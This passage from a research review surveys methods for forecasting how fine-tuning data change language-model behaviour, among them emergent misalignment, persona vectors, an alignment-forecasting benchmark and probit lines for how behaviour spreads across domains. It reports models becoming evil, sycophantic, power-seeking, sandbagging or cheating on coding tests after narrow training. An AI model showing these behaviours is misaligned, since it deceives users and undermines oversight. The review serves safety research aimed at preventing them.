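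Other internal signals are more stable. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a correctness probe trained on an early checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 had an AUC-ROC of about 0.75 on the last one. Developers could use such a probe to monitor later checkpoints with little compute, but it needs each checkpoint's hidden states, so it cannot predict performance before that checkpoint exists.

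### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

More pretraining can improve a model but make it a worse starting point for fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, performance kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

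These checkpoints came from different points in one run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained separate models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, loss on ordinary text rose more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised this loss more in models pretrained for longer. Springer and colleagues call this pattern progressive sensitivity. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, the extra damage outweighs the improvement from pretraining for longer.

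A simplified two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. In a network of width d, with noise of standard deviation γ, learning another feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by:

change in loss = 2dγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the additional damage from noise, and the second is the benefit of learning the feature. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Weak features, which the network learns last, therefore make the noisy network worse.

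Lower learning rates in fine-tuning can reduce the damage, but they may also prevent the model from learning the new task well. The result seems to conflict with Liu, Xie and colleagues' finding that longer training led to flatter minima and better performance on later tasks. However, their models had almost reached the lowest possible loss, which models pretrained on web text rarely do.

Sensitivity to noise can be measured before fine-tuning, so it might warn of damage from fine-tuning. In these experiments, noise and fine-tuning both did more damage to models with more pretraining. This does not show that the noise test could tell which of two equally pretrained models is more fragile.

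## Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning from its data

The noise test of Springer and colleagues gives some warning that fine-tuning will damage a model, whatever the fine-tuning data contain. The data can also change behaviour unrelated to their topic. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, but had given none before fine-tuning.

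According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes how training on other narrow datasets, such as harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, can also cause misaligned answers to quite different prompts.

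Such data does not always cause emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reran the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and all four became less aligned. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of 12 open models became significantly misaligned with both random seeds, and stopping the training early mostly avoided the problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A developer therefore can't be sure how a dataset will affect a given model just from knowing that it contains bad code or bad advice.

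### Persona vectors

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out the explanation that fine-tuning may shift the model towards a persona (a consistent pattern of behaviour that can appear across many topics). On this view, training on insecure code moves the hidden states in an existing "evil" direction. If so, researchers should be able to find that direction before training and check whether the training examples point along it.

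Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Persona Vectors*. It has four steps:

1. Write one instruction that elicits a trait, such as evil, and one that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions. Keep only coherent answers that show the intended behaviour, as judged by another model.
3. Record the hidden states at one layer and average them over the tokens of each answer, then over all answers of each kind.
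4. Subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector v, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the averages with and without the trait:

v = h⁺ − h⁻

Adding v to the hidden states as the model answers makes the trait more common, and subtracting v makes it less common. This technique, called steering, shows that v affects behaviour.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, Runjin Chen and colleagues compare each training response yᵢ with the response yᵢ′ that the model would itself have given to the same prompt xᵢ. With h(x, y) as the average hidden state over the response, the projection difference for n examples is:

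ΔP = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ means that only its direction matters. In an invented two-dimensional example, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the training responses average (3, 1) and the model's own responses average (1, 0.5). Their projections are 2.6 and 1.0, so the projection difference is 1.6. Subtracting the model's own projection helps account for prompts that would produce a high projection with any answer. A request for a villain's speech, for instance, may move even the model's usual response along the evil direction.

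Runjin Chen and colleagues tested projection difference on the traits of evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on datasets that ranged from openly malicious answers to faulty medical advice and wrong mathematics. Datasets with a higher projection difference generally led to more of the trait. After fine-tuning, the distance that the hidden states had moved along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the model showed that trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97.

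The projection difference of single examples largely separated responses with a trait from ordinary ones. It also identified risky examples in a large collection of real conversations. Models fine-tuned on the conversations with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random ones, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed it. The main drawback is that the model has to generate its own response to every training prompt.

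### Persona vectors form early in pretraining

This kind of forecast requires the direction to exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for persona vectors in 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026). These checkpoints do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character instead ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue the description.

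They tested each vector by steering with it:

h′ = h + cμ · v/‖v‖

Here μ is the average norm of the hidden states at that layer, so the strength c is comparable across checkpoints. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, with and without steering.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method can't find them until the model writes coherent text. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but steering towards humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

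The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. Training on preferred answers weakened the effect for evil and sycophancy but did not remove it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in Apertus-8B, where vectors existed at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

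These results make it more plausible that fine-tuning strengthens patterns the model already has. But they are about steering, and do not show whether an early vector can forecast a dataset's effect.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They argue that harmful behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data in the original model's hidden states. For each test prompt x, they measured its distance from the average training prompt m:

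distance = 1 − cos(h(x), m)

The experiments used six models, four harmful datasets and 822 prompts from real chats, each chosen because it could plausibly get a harmful answer. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers became averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the closer prompts had not already been more likely to get harmful answers.

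The reported correlation somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Li, Dai and colleagues grouped prompts at similar distances and averaged their scores, which removes much of the noise in individual answers, and they reported the layer with the best correlation. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which could itself allow more harmful answers.

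Changing only the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The direction that separates aligned from misaligned answers also varied with the training data. In OLMo models, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

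This is good evidence against a single direction for all emergent misalignment. It is weaker evidence against the projection difference, because Li, Dai and colleagues extracted these directions from models that were already misaligned, whereas a forecast uses a vector from the original model. *An Emergent Mirage* also casts doubt on internal signatures, because it reports that hidden states drifted back and forth during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

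Distance did not predict how misalignment changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or added random tokens. A direction fitted to the scores of fine-tuned models did better, but fitting it requires fine-tuning models first. Zhang and colleagues also needed alignment scores from fine-tuned models to fit their predictor.

### Simulating training by adding the data's average

*From Data to Behavior* describes a method that needs neither a persona vector nor a fitted predictor. It averages the original model's hidden states at the last token of each training example. It then adds this average m to the hidden states a at every layer while the model answers test questions:

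a′ = a + cm

The answers are a forecast of what the model would say after fine-tuning. The main test used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. People and language models had filtered the training data to remove any apparent connection to the preferred animal, place or politician. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each as its favourite.

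| Preference in the data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also reported the best result over strengths c from 0 to 8. Someone who doesn't yet know the outcome may not be able to tell which strength is best. At high strengths, the model wrote nonsense.

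The method correctly predicted that four datasets would make the model less safe, but not which would be worst. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the rate of unsafe answers the most, from 40.75% to 47.85%. The highest forecast was 52.1%, for ordinary instructions without safety topics, where the actual rate was 44.85%. A forecast takes about 450 seconds on one processor, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, so it could serve as a first check.

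### The Alignment Forecasting benchmark

These tests cover few models and traits, and their methods need hidden states, which companies do not provide for models such as GPT-4.1. *Alignment Forecasting* instead has a language model read the fine-tuning data and predict its effects. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy.

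Most of the datasets have 1,000 examples. Ten datasets contain a subtle failure in one field, such as flattering business advice, and six contain only correct answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of chat data, most of them with 10%, 25% or 50% bad examples mixed in. For each type of failure, the fine-tuned models answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, with one misaligned option per question. A failure counted as emerging if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

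Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of forecaster on the 426 test cases, all of which combined a new model with a new dataset:

| Forecaster | Information about the case | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | Description and 100 training examples | 0.448 |
| Best of 17 leading models (Claude Opus 4.6) | The same | 0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned to forecast | The same | 0.682 |
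| Leading models shown earlier outcomes | The same, plus results of weaker models on this dataset | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with four signals | The same, plus the signals described below | 0.785 |
| Regression on the four signals | The signals only | 0.801 |

The target models made poor forecasts of themselves, but they were also weaker than the other forecasters, so this result does not show that models are especially bad at introspection. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the same signals as the regression, it ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.206 compared with the regression's 0.134.

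The first signal, α, is how often this type of failure emerged in the training cases. The second, γ, comes from reading the data. One language model searches the dataset and writes a short report on its harmful patterns, and another uses the report to rate how coherently the data push a model towards the failure in question. The third is broad spillover, B, the highest such rating for any of the 16 failures:

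B = max over failures f of γ_f

The idea is that a dataset pushing strongly towards one kind of misbehaviour often causes others. B correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. The last signal, b, is how often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted forecast is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

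The probability p is about 12% when all four signals are average, and about 48% when B and γ are both one standard deviation higher. B and γ are almost the same number in most cases (correlation 0.97), and removing either one leaves the forecasts about as good, so the negative weight on γ does not mean that coherent bad data are safer.

Removing both, so that the forecaster never reads the data, lowers AUC-ROC from 0.797 to 0.736 in a slightly simpler version of the system. The drop is larger, from 0.79 to 0.70, on the practical task of predicting which dataset will cause a particular failure. But reading the data did not help rank cases within one dataset. Only b differs between models, and it adds little, so the system mainly estimates how risky a dataset is and is little help in predicting which of two models the data would affect more.

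The benchmark also used only one training recipe per model, so it does not show how accurate the forecasts would be with a different learning rate or choice of layers to train.

### Filtering the data

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean training data. In each round, the system forecasts likely failures, and a language model removes examples that show them. They tested this on a mixture with known bad examples, including examples of sandbagging, where the assistant deliberately does poor work. With the forecasts, the language model found 21% of the sandbagging examples, up from 2%. Rewording the instructions without giving forecasts raised the share to 9%, so the forecasts helped, but the model still missed most of these examples.

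The next test used 1,000 real conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. The system removed 244 of them. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned choices, averaged over 15 types of failure.

| Target model | No filtering | Forecast-guided filtering | 244 random examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
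| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |

Filtering reduced misalignment in all three models, but removing random examples reduced it more in GPT-4.1. The reductions were tiny in every model except Qwen3.5-4B because the conversations contained little misalignment to remove. When Chen and colleagues made 10% of the data sycophantic, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

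They then used Petri to test GPT-4.1 in open conversation. In Petri, one model talks to the target for up to 30 turns, and a judge model rates the transcript from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Fine-tuning raised the average rating by 0.13 without filtering and 0.09 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster had learned from multiple-choice results, which may not match what models do in long conversations.

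### The prompt used in training

How far a behaviour spreads depends on more than the data. Developers often fine-tune with a fixed system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, and the behaviour may or may not appear under other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a chat model has a default persona which influences its behaviour under every prompt. If so, training under a prompt that elicits something close to this default should change behaviour under all prompts, while training under a very different prompt should have a more local effect.

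To test this, they fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. Each behaviour was trained under 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They defined narrowness as:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The predictor was the distance between the training prompt and the default prompt. The researchers ran 10,000 web texts through the original model under each prompt, averaged the hidden states at the last token for each prompt, and took 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, over a range of layers.

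Behaviours spread less when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Each correlation within a behaviour was calculated from only 15 prompts, and Zhao and colleagues say distance should be used to compare prompts, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread. They tested only explicit system prompts, but context can also build up over a conversation.

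Changing the distance gives stronger evidence. The researchers first used unrelated web text to train Qwen to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then trained the behaviours under this prompt, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

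Zhao and colleagues kept behaviours local with the opposite intervention, a penalty for changing the model's responses under the default prompt. Without the penalty, Qwen trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With it, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. In reinforcement learning on coding problems, a similar penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

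### Traits that nobody thought to test

Most of these methods require someone to name a trait in advance, so a forecaster that checks for evil and sycophancy may miss other harmful changes. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) show in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that such changes can be hard to guess. They trained three models towards each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all the others. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests, while training them to claim sentience often made them more power-seeking.

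Running the same fine-tuning on other models predicted these side effects best, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show the trait, without any training, gave 0.58. Claude Opus 5.5, which had only descriptions of the experiment and the traits, reached about 0.35, and forecasts based on how traits correlate in people reached 0.32. Instructing the model is therefore a useful way to look for side effects without training, although it covers only the traits on the list. The side effects of reinforcement learning also differed considerably from those of fine-tuning on examples (a correlation of 0.42), so a forecast for one may not apply to the other.

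Chen and colleagues suggest using broad spillover to forecast whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all. They could test this by fitting the forecaster without some types of failure and checking whether it still flags datasets that cause them, but they have not yet done so. Mukherjee and colleagues use the rate of a trait in one field to predict its rate in another, so they also need to know which trait to measure.

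Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the data instead of a list of traits. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their data, called Dolci, consist of pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. They group features that tend to occur together, and group the pairs by topic. For a feature group m and topic k, the score is:

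Δ(k, m) = average of u_m within topic k − average of u_m elsewhere

Here u_m is positive when the features in group m appear more in the better response than in the worse one. A high score suggests that training will make the model use these features more on that topic. A language model then describes each group of features in words, so nobody needs to name the behaviour beforehand.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and compared the predicted changes in its features with the actual changes. R² was 0.9 for this method and 0.58 for a version that measures how responses differ for particular kinds of prompt. Some of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures do not measure how well the method predicts behaviour on out-of-distribution prompts.

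The search found problems that few people would have thought to look for. Some examples rewarded flattery in answers about physics. Others rewarded adding links to answers on sensitive topics, and the trained model made up most of the links it added. The data also rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests in standard safety tests than it had before training. But the method can only find behaviours that the autoencoder's features capture, and someone still has to recognise which predicted changes are harmful.

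## How far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads to other domains

After fine-tuning a model, a developer can use its answers, and not only the training data, to predict side effects. Suppose the data contained bad medical advice. The developer measures how often the model now gives bad medical advice and uses that rate to predict how often it will give bad advice about cooking or home repairs. This forecast comes later than one made from the data, but it reflects how well the model learned the behaviour and requires no access to hidden states. The method developed from research on image classifiers.

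### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, on images like their training images and on images from other sources. Most models were less accurate on the images from other sources, but by a predictable amount. On a graph of one accuracy against the other, the models lay close to a curve, which a probit transform turned into a nearly straight line.

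The transform uses the normal distribution, or bell curve. Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below the point z standard deviations above the mean, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of Φ, so it turns 84% into 1. It spreads out rates near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 84% to 98% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 84%.

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, the line had an R² of at least 0.995 on each of two newer test sets, which were built much like the original. For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, its regularisation, the amount of training data or the length of training moved it along the line but not off it.

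A simplified case shows where such a line can come from. Two classes of data form round clouds of spread σ, centred on opposite points μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). If new data bring the centres closer by a factor m and widen the clouds by a factor s, the expression inside Φ changes by the same factor for every classifier:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (m/s) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

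With m = 0.7 and s = 1, classifiers with ID accuracies of 84% and 98% have OOD accuracies of about 76% and 92%. The argument requires the clouds to widen by the same factor in every direction. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 images. Noise with the same pattern of variation as the images gave an R² of 0.93, while noise equally strong in every direction gave 0.44.

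Other changes in the data almost eliminated the relation. Models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on samples from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the data contain spurious correlations, the relation stays curved even after the transform. Shortcuts also make the method fail for the 100 BERTs, whose MNLI scores were too similar to predict their very different HANS scores.

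### The same line for unsafe advice and sycophancy

Mukherjee and colleagues replaced accuracy with the share of answers that show a persona. If p_ID is this rate in the training domain and p_OOD the rate in another domain, their prediction is:

Φ⁻¹(p_OOD) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(p_ID)

Each pair of domains has its own intercept a and slope b. This example uses the invented values a = −0.5 and b = 0.6:

| Rate in the training domain | After the transform | Prediction: −0.5 + 0.6 × the transformed rate | Predicted rate elsewhere |
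|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

The experiments used five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen models, a Llama, an OLMo and Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer. For the unsafe persona, the training data contained bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports, and the tests covered both plus cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For sycophancy, the training data covered law or medicine, and the tests covered both plus finance, security and sports. Another language model judged the answers.

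The lines fitted all five models closely, with an R² of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison, but were less reliable for models left out of the fit. Leaving out a whole model family, such as both Qwen models, made the predictions only slightly worse:

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R², one model left out | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median error, one model left out | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |
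| Median R², one model family left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Median error, one model family left out | 11.2 points | 10.6 points |

The errors were about the same size for both personas, so R² was probably lower for unsafe advice mainly because the actual rates varied less. Predictions with an error of 10 points can distinguish a model that rarely gives unsafe advice from one that often does, but they can't guarantee that a model's rate is low.

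OLMo was the clearest exception, with a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice 31% of the time, and further training raises its rate of unsafe sports advice from 50% to 84%. The medical rate would rise to 37% with OLMo's slope and to between 46% and 56% with the other slopes. A developer who had fitted the line on other models would have overestimated how quickly the behaviour spreads in OLMo.

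The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues used two sets of judging instructions on the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs. Under their own instructions, 25.4% were classified as unsafe, while 4.3% were classified as misaligned under the stricter instructions from the first emergent misalignment experiment. Both sets produced roughly straight lines, but a forecaster has to use the same judge for every rate.

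The method also needs earlier models with known rates in both domains. It can spare researchers from testing a new model in a familiar domain, but it can't predict how far a behaviour will spread to a domain where nobody has measured it.

### Learning less and spreading less

In these experiments, gentler training (a lower learning rate, shorter training or stronger weight decay) mostly moved a model down the same line. The behaviour spread less because the model had learned it less well in the training domain. For the larger Qwen model, changing the weight decay or using LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, altered the slope by at most 0.13. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the learning rate in all five models, but varied weight decay and the length of training only in that Qwen model.

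*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* seems to contradict this. Models that became broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. GPT-4o had no available checkpoints, but training it at 3% of the default learning rate avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

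A line with a low intercept could produce the same pattern, however. With an invented intercept of −3 and a slope of 1, the predictions are:

| Rate in the training domain | Predicted rate elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 84% | 2.3% |
| 98% | 16% |

A model on this line would have learned most of the task before anyone noticed a problem elsewhere. This is only a possible explanation, because the study measured average alignment scores instead of rates and did not fit such a line.

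Stopping early was much less useful when the training data contained reckless medical advice. Broad misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the training progress on average, and stopping early enough to avoid it left every model with less than 90% of its task performance. Many of the test questions concerned harm and safety, so they were closer to medical advice than to code. The domains that Mukherjee and colleagues compared were also fairly close to one another, since all involved giving advice.

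Model size may matter too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a correlation between size and misalignment of 0.67 after training on code and 0.90 after training on medical advice. On code, the effect was consistent across seeds only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Larger models might learn the behaviour more strongly or follow a different line, but the five models used to fit the lines were too small to show which.

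A line may not carry over to a different dataset on the same topic either. *An Emergent Mirage* found that a difference in length between the good and bad responses largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. When the lengths were similar, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Which layers to train

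The choice of layers changed the slope more than any of these settings did. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons, each for one model and one pair of domains. The slope from medicine to home repairs, for all models together, was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. Training early layers sometimes made the behaviour spread more readily than training the whole model. For example, OLMo's slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 with the first three layers, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with the last three.

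A lower slope does not guarantee less spread, because the intercept may be higher. The researchers therefore paired runs of the same model whose rates of unsafe advice in the training domain were within two percentage points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons in other domains, training the last layers gave a lower rate 63.2% of the time, with a median difference of 2 points. But when both runs gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain, training the last layers gave a lower rate in 94.4% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. Training late layers therefore reduces spread mainly when the model has learned the behaviour well. Three-quarters of the comparisons came from one Qwen model, so the result is less certain for other models.

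Sycophancy was an exception to this pattern. It was about as common in other domains as in the training domain, whether training changed early or late layers. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that the model treats other domains like the training domain.

Useful skills may also spread less when training changes only late layers. The researchers trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. The slope again fell as they trained later layers. They scored the answers against reference answers rather than with a judge model, so judge bias can't explain the pattern.

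It is still unclear why depth matters. One possible explanation is that some layers contain features that produce unsafe behaviour in many domains. To look for such layers, Mukherjee and colleagues steered the larger Qwen model towards unsafe advice at one layer at a time. Steering caused the most unsafe advice at middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. How well steering at a layer elicits a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how far the behaviour will spread when training changes that layer.

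### Why a model learns the broad behaviour

Training data made up of bad medical advice fits at least two rules, "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything", but models fine-tuned on it often learn the broad rule. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues explained this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* by showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the training data well, and stable if further small changes raise the training loss only slightly.

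This resembles two older ideas about generalisation. A rule without exceptions usually has a shorter description than one that applies only to medicine, and a stable solution lies on a flat part of the loss surface.

Zhang and colleagues looked for training settings that would make misalignment spread less beyond the training domain. In most cases, models with a lower loss on their narrow training data were also more misaligned on other questions. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and searched for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. On 24 questions, the largest alignment gap in such a pair was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. On larger sets of 200 and 320 questions, the gap was at most about 4 points, so most of the 17-point gap was probably noise.

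This is what we would expect if the narrow solution is hard to reach, but it is weak evidence for the explanation. The search covered only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule may be a poor way to find narrow solutions. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how flat the loss was around their models, which would have tested stability more directly.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) had more success with a method that acts inside the model. It identified a small set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour and discouraged the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six training domains, this reduced broad misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the training task. A narrow solution therefore exists, at least in these models. But with longer training, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. The efficiency and stability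 account would predict this drift back to the broad solution.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that broad misalignment was hard to separate from the narrow behaviour being trained. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical responses after being told that the speaker was either reckless or cautious. The differences between the model's hidden states in the two cases gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated domains. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. However, removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

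Nadaf also measured how sharply the loss curved along related directions in the weights. None of them was flat, and their total curvature was about seven times that of random directions. This counts against the idea that broad misalignment spreads because the weights can change along a persona direction with little effect on the loss. It does not refute the stability account, which compares a broad solution with a narrow one, because Nadaf did not compare the curvature around the two.

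### Where the behaviour appears

Even a fine-tuned behaviour that spreads broadly does not affect all questions equally. Zhang and colleagues used a model's hidden states from before fine-tuning to predict which questions would get harmful answers afterwards. They projected each question's states onto 150 random directions and fitted a regression to the fine-tuned model's scores. On questions left out of the fit, R² was between 0.22 and 0.52. Hidden states from the pretrained model, before any chat training, gave similar results, so part of the pattern dates from pretraining.

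Test questions that were more similar to the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed more like them. For each question, the researchers measured how much of its original hidden state lay along the main directions of the training prompts. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the question's shift after fine-tuning matched the shifts of the training prompts, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts' directions explained 26%.

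Li, Dai and colleagues' distance measure predicted where harmful behaviour appears after fine-tuning, but gave no consistent result for models that were only told to be evil. Its correlation with how evil the answers were averaged −0.75 in four models fine-tuned on insecure code, but −0.08 when the same models had an evil system prompt instead. Fine-tuning therefore did not simply give the models a uniformly evil persona. Differences in similarity might also explain why some pairs of domains have steeper lines than others, but neither study tested this.

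The first step of training partly predicts where a behaviour will appear. Nadaf calculated how much this step would shift the model's preference towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of prompts. These predictions correlated with the actual shifts during training at 0.77 to 0.80. But the method also worked for insecure code presented as educational, so it mostly identified prompts on which the model's preferences are easy to change.

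### When the training domain gives no warning

A behaviour can be harmless in the training domain but harmful in another. For example, keeping data is good advice for researchers, but it may not be for an app developer who holds users' private data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on three sets of harmless answers. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across the models.

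| Harmless training data | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex for breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of users' data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Counting misaligned answers in the training domain would have given no warning, because the answers there were appropriate. General tests would not have helped much either, since none of these models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the eight questions from the first emergent misalignment experiment. A developer could instead count how often the model recommends keeping data, but would first have to realise that this advice could be harmful in other domains.

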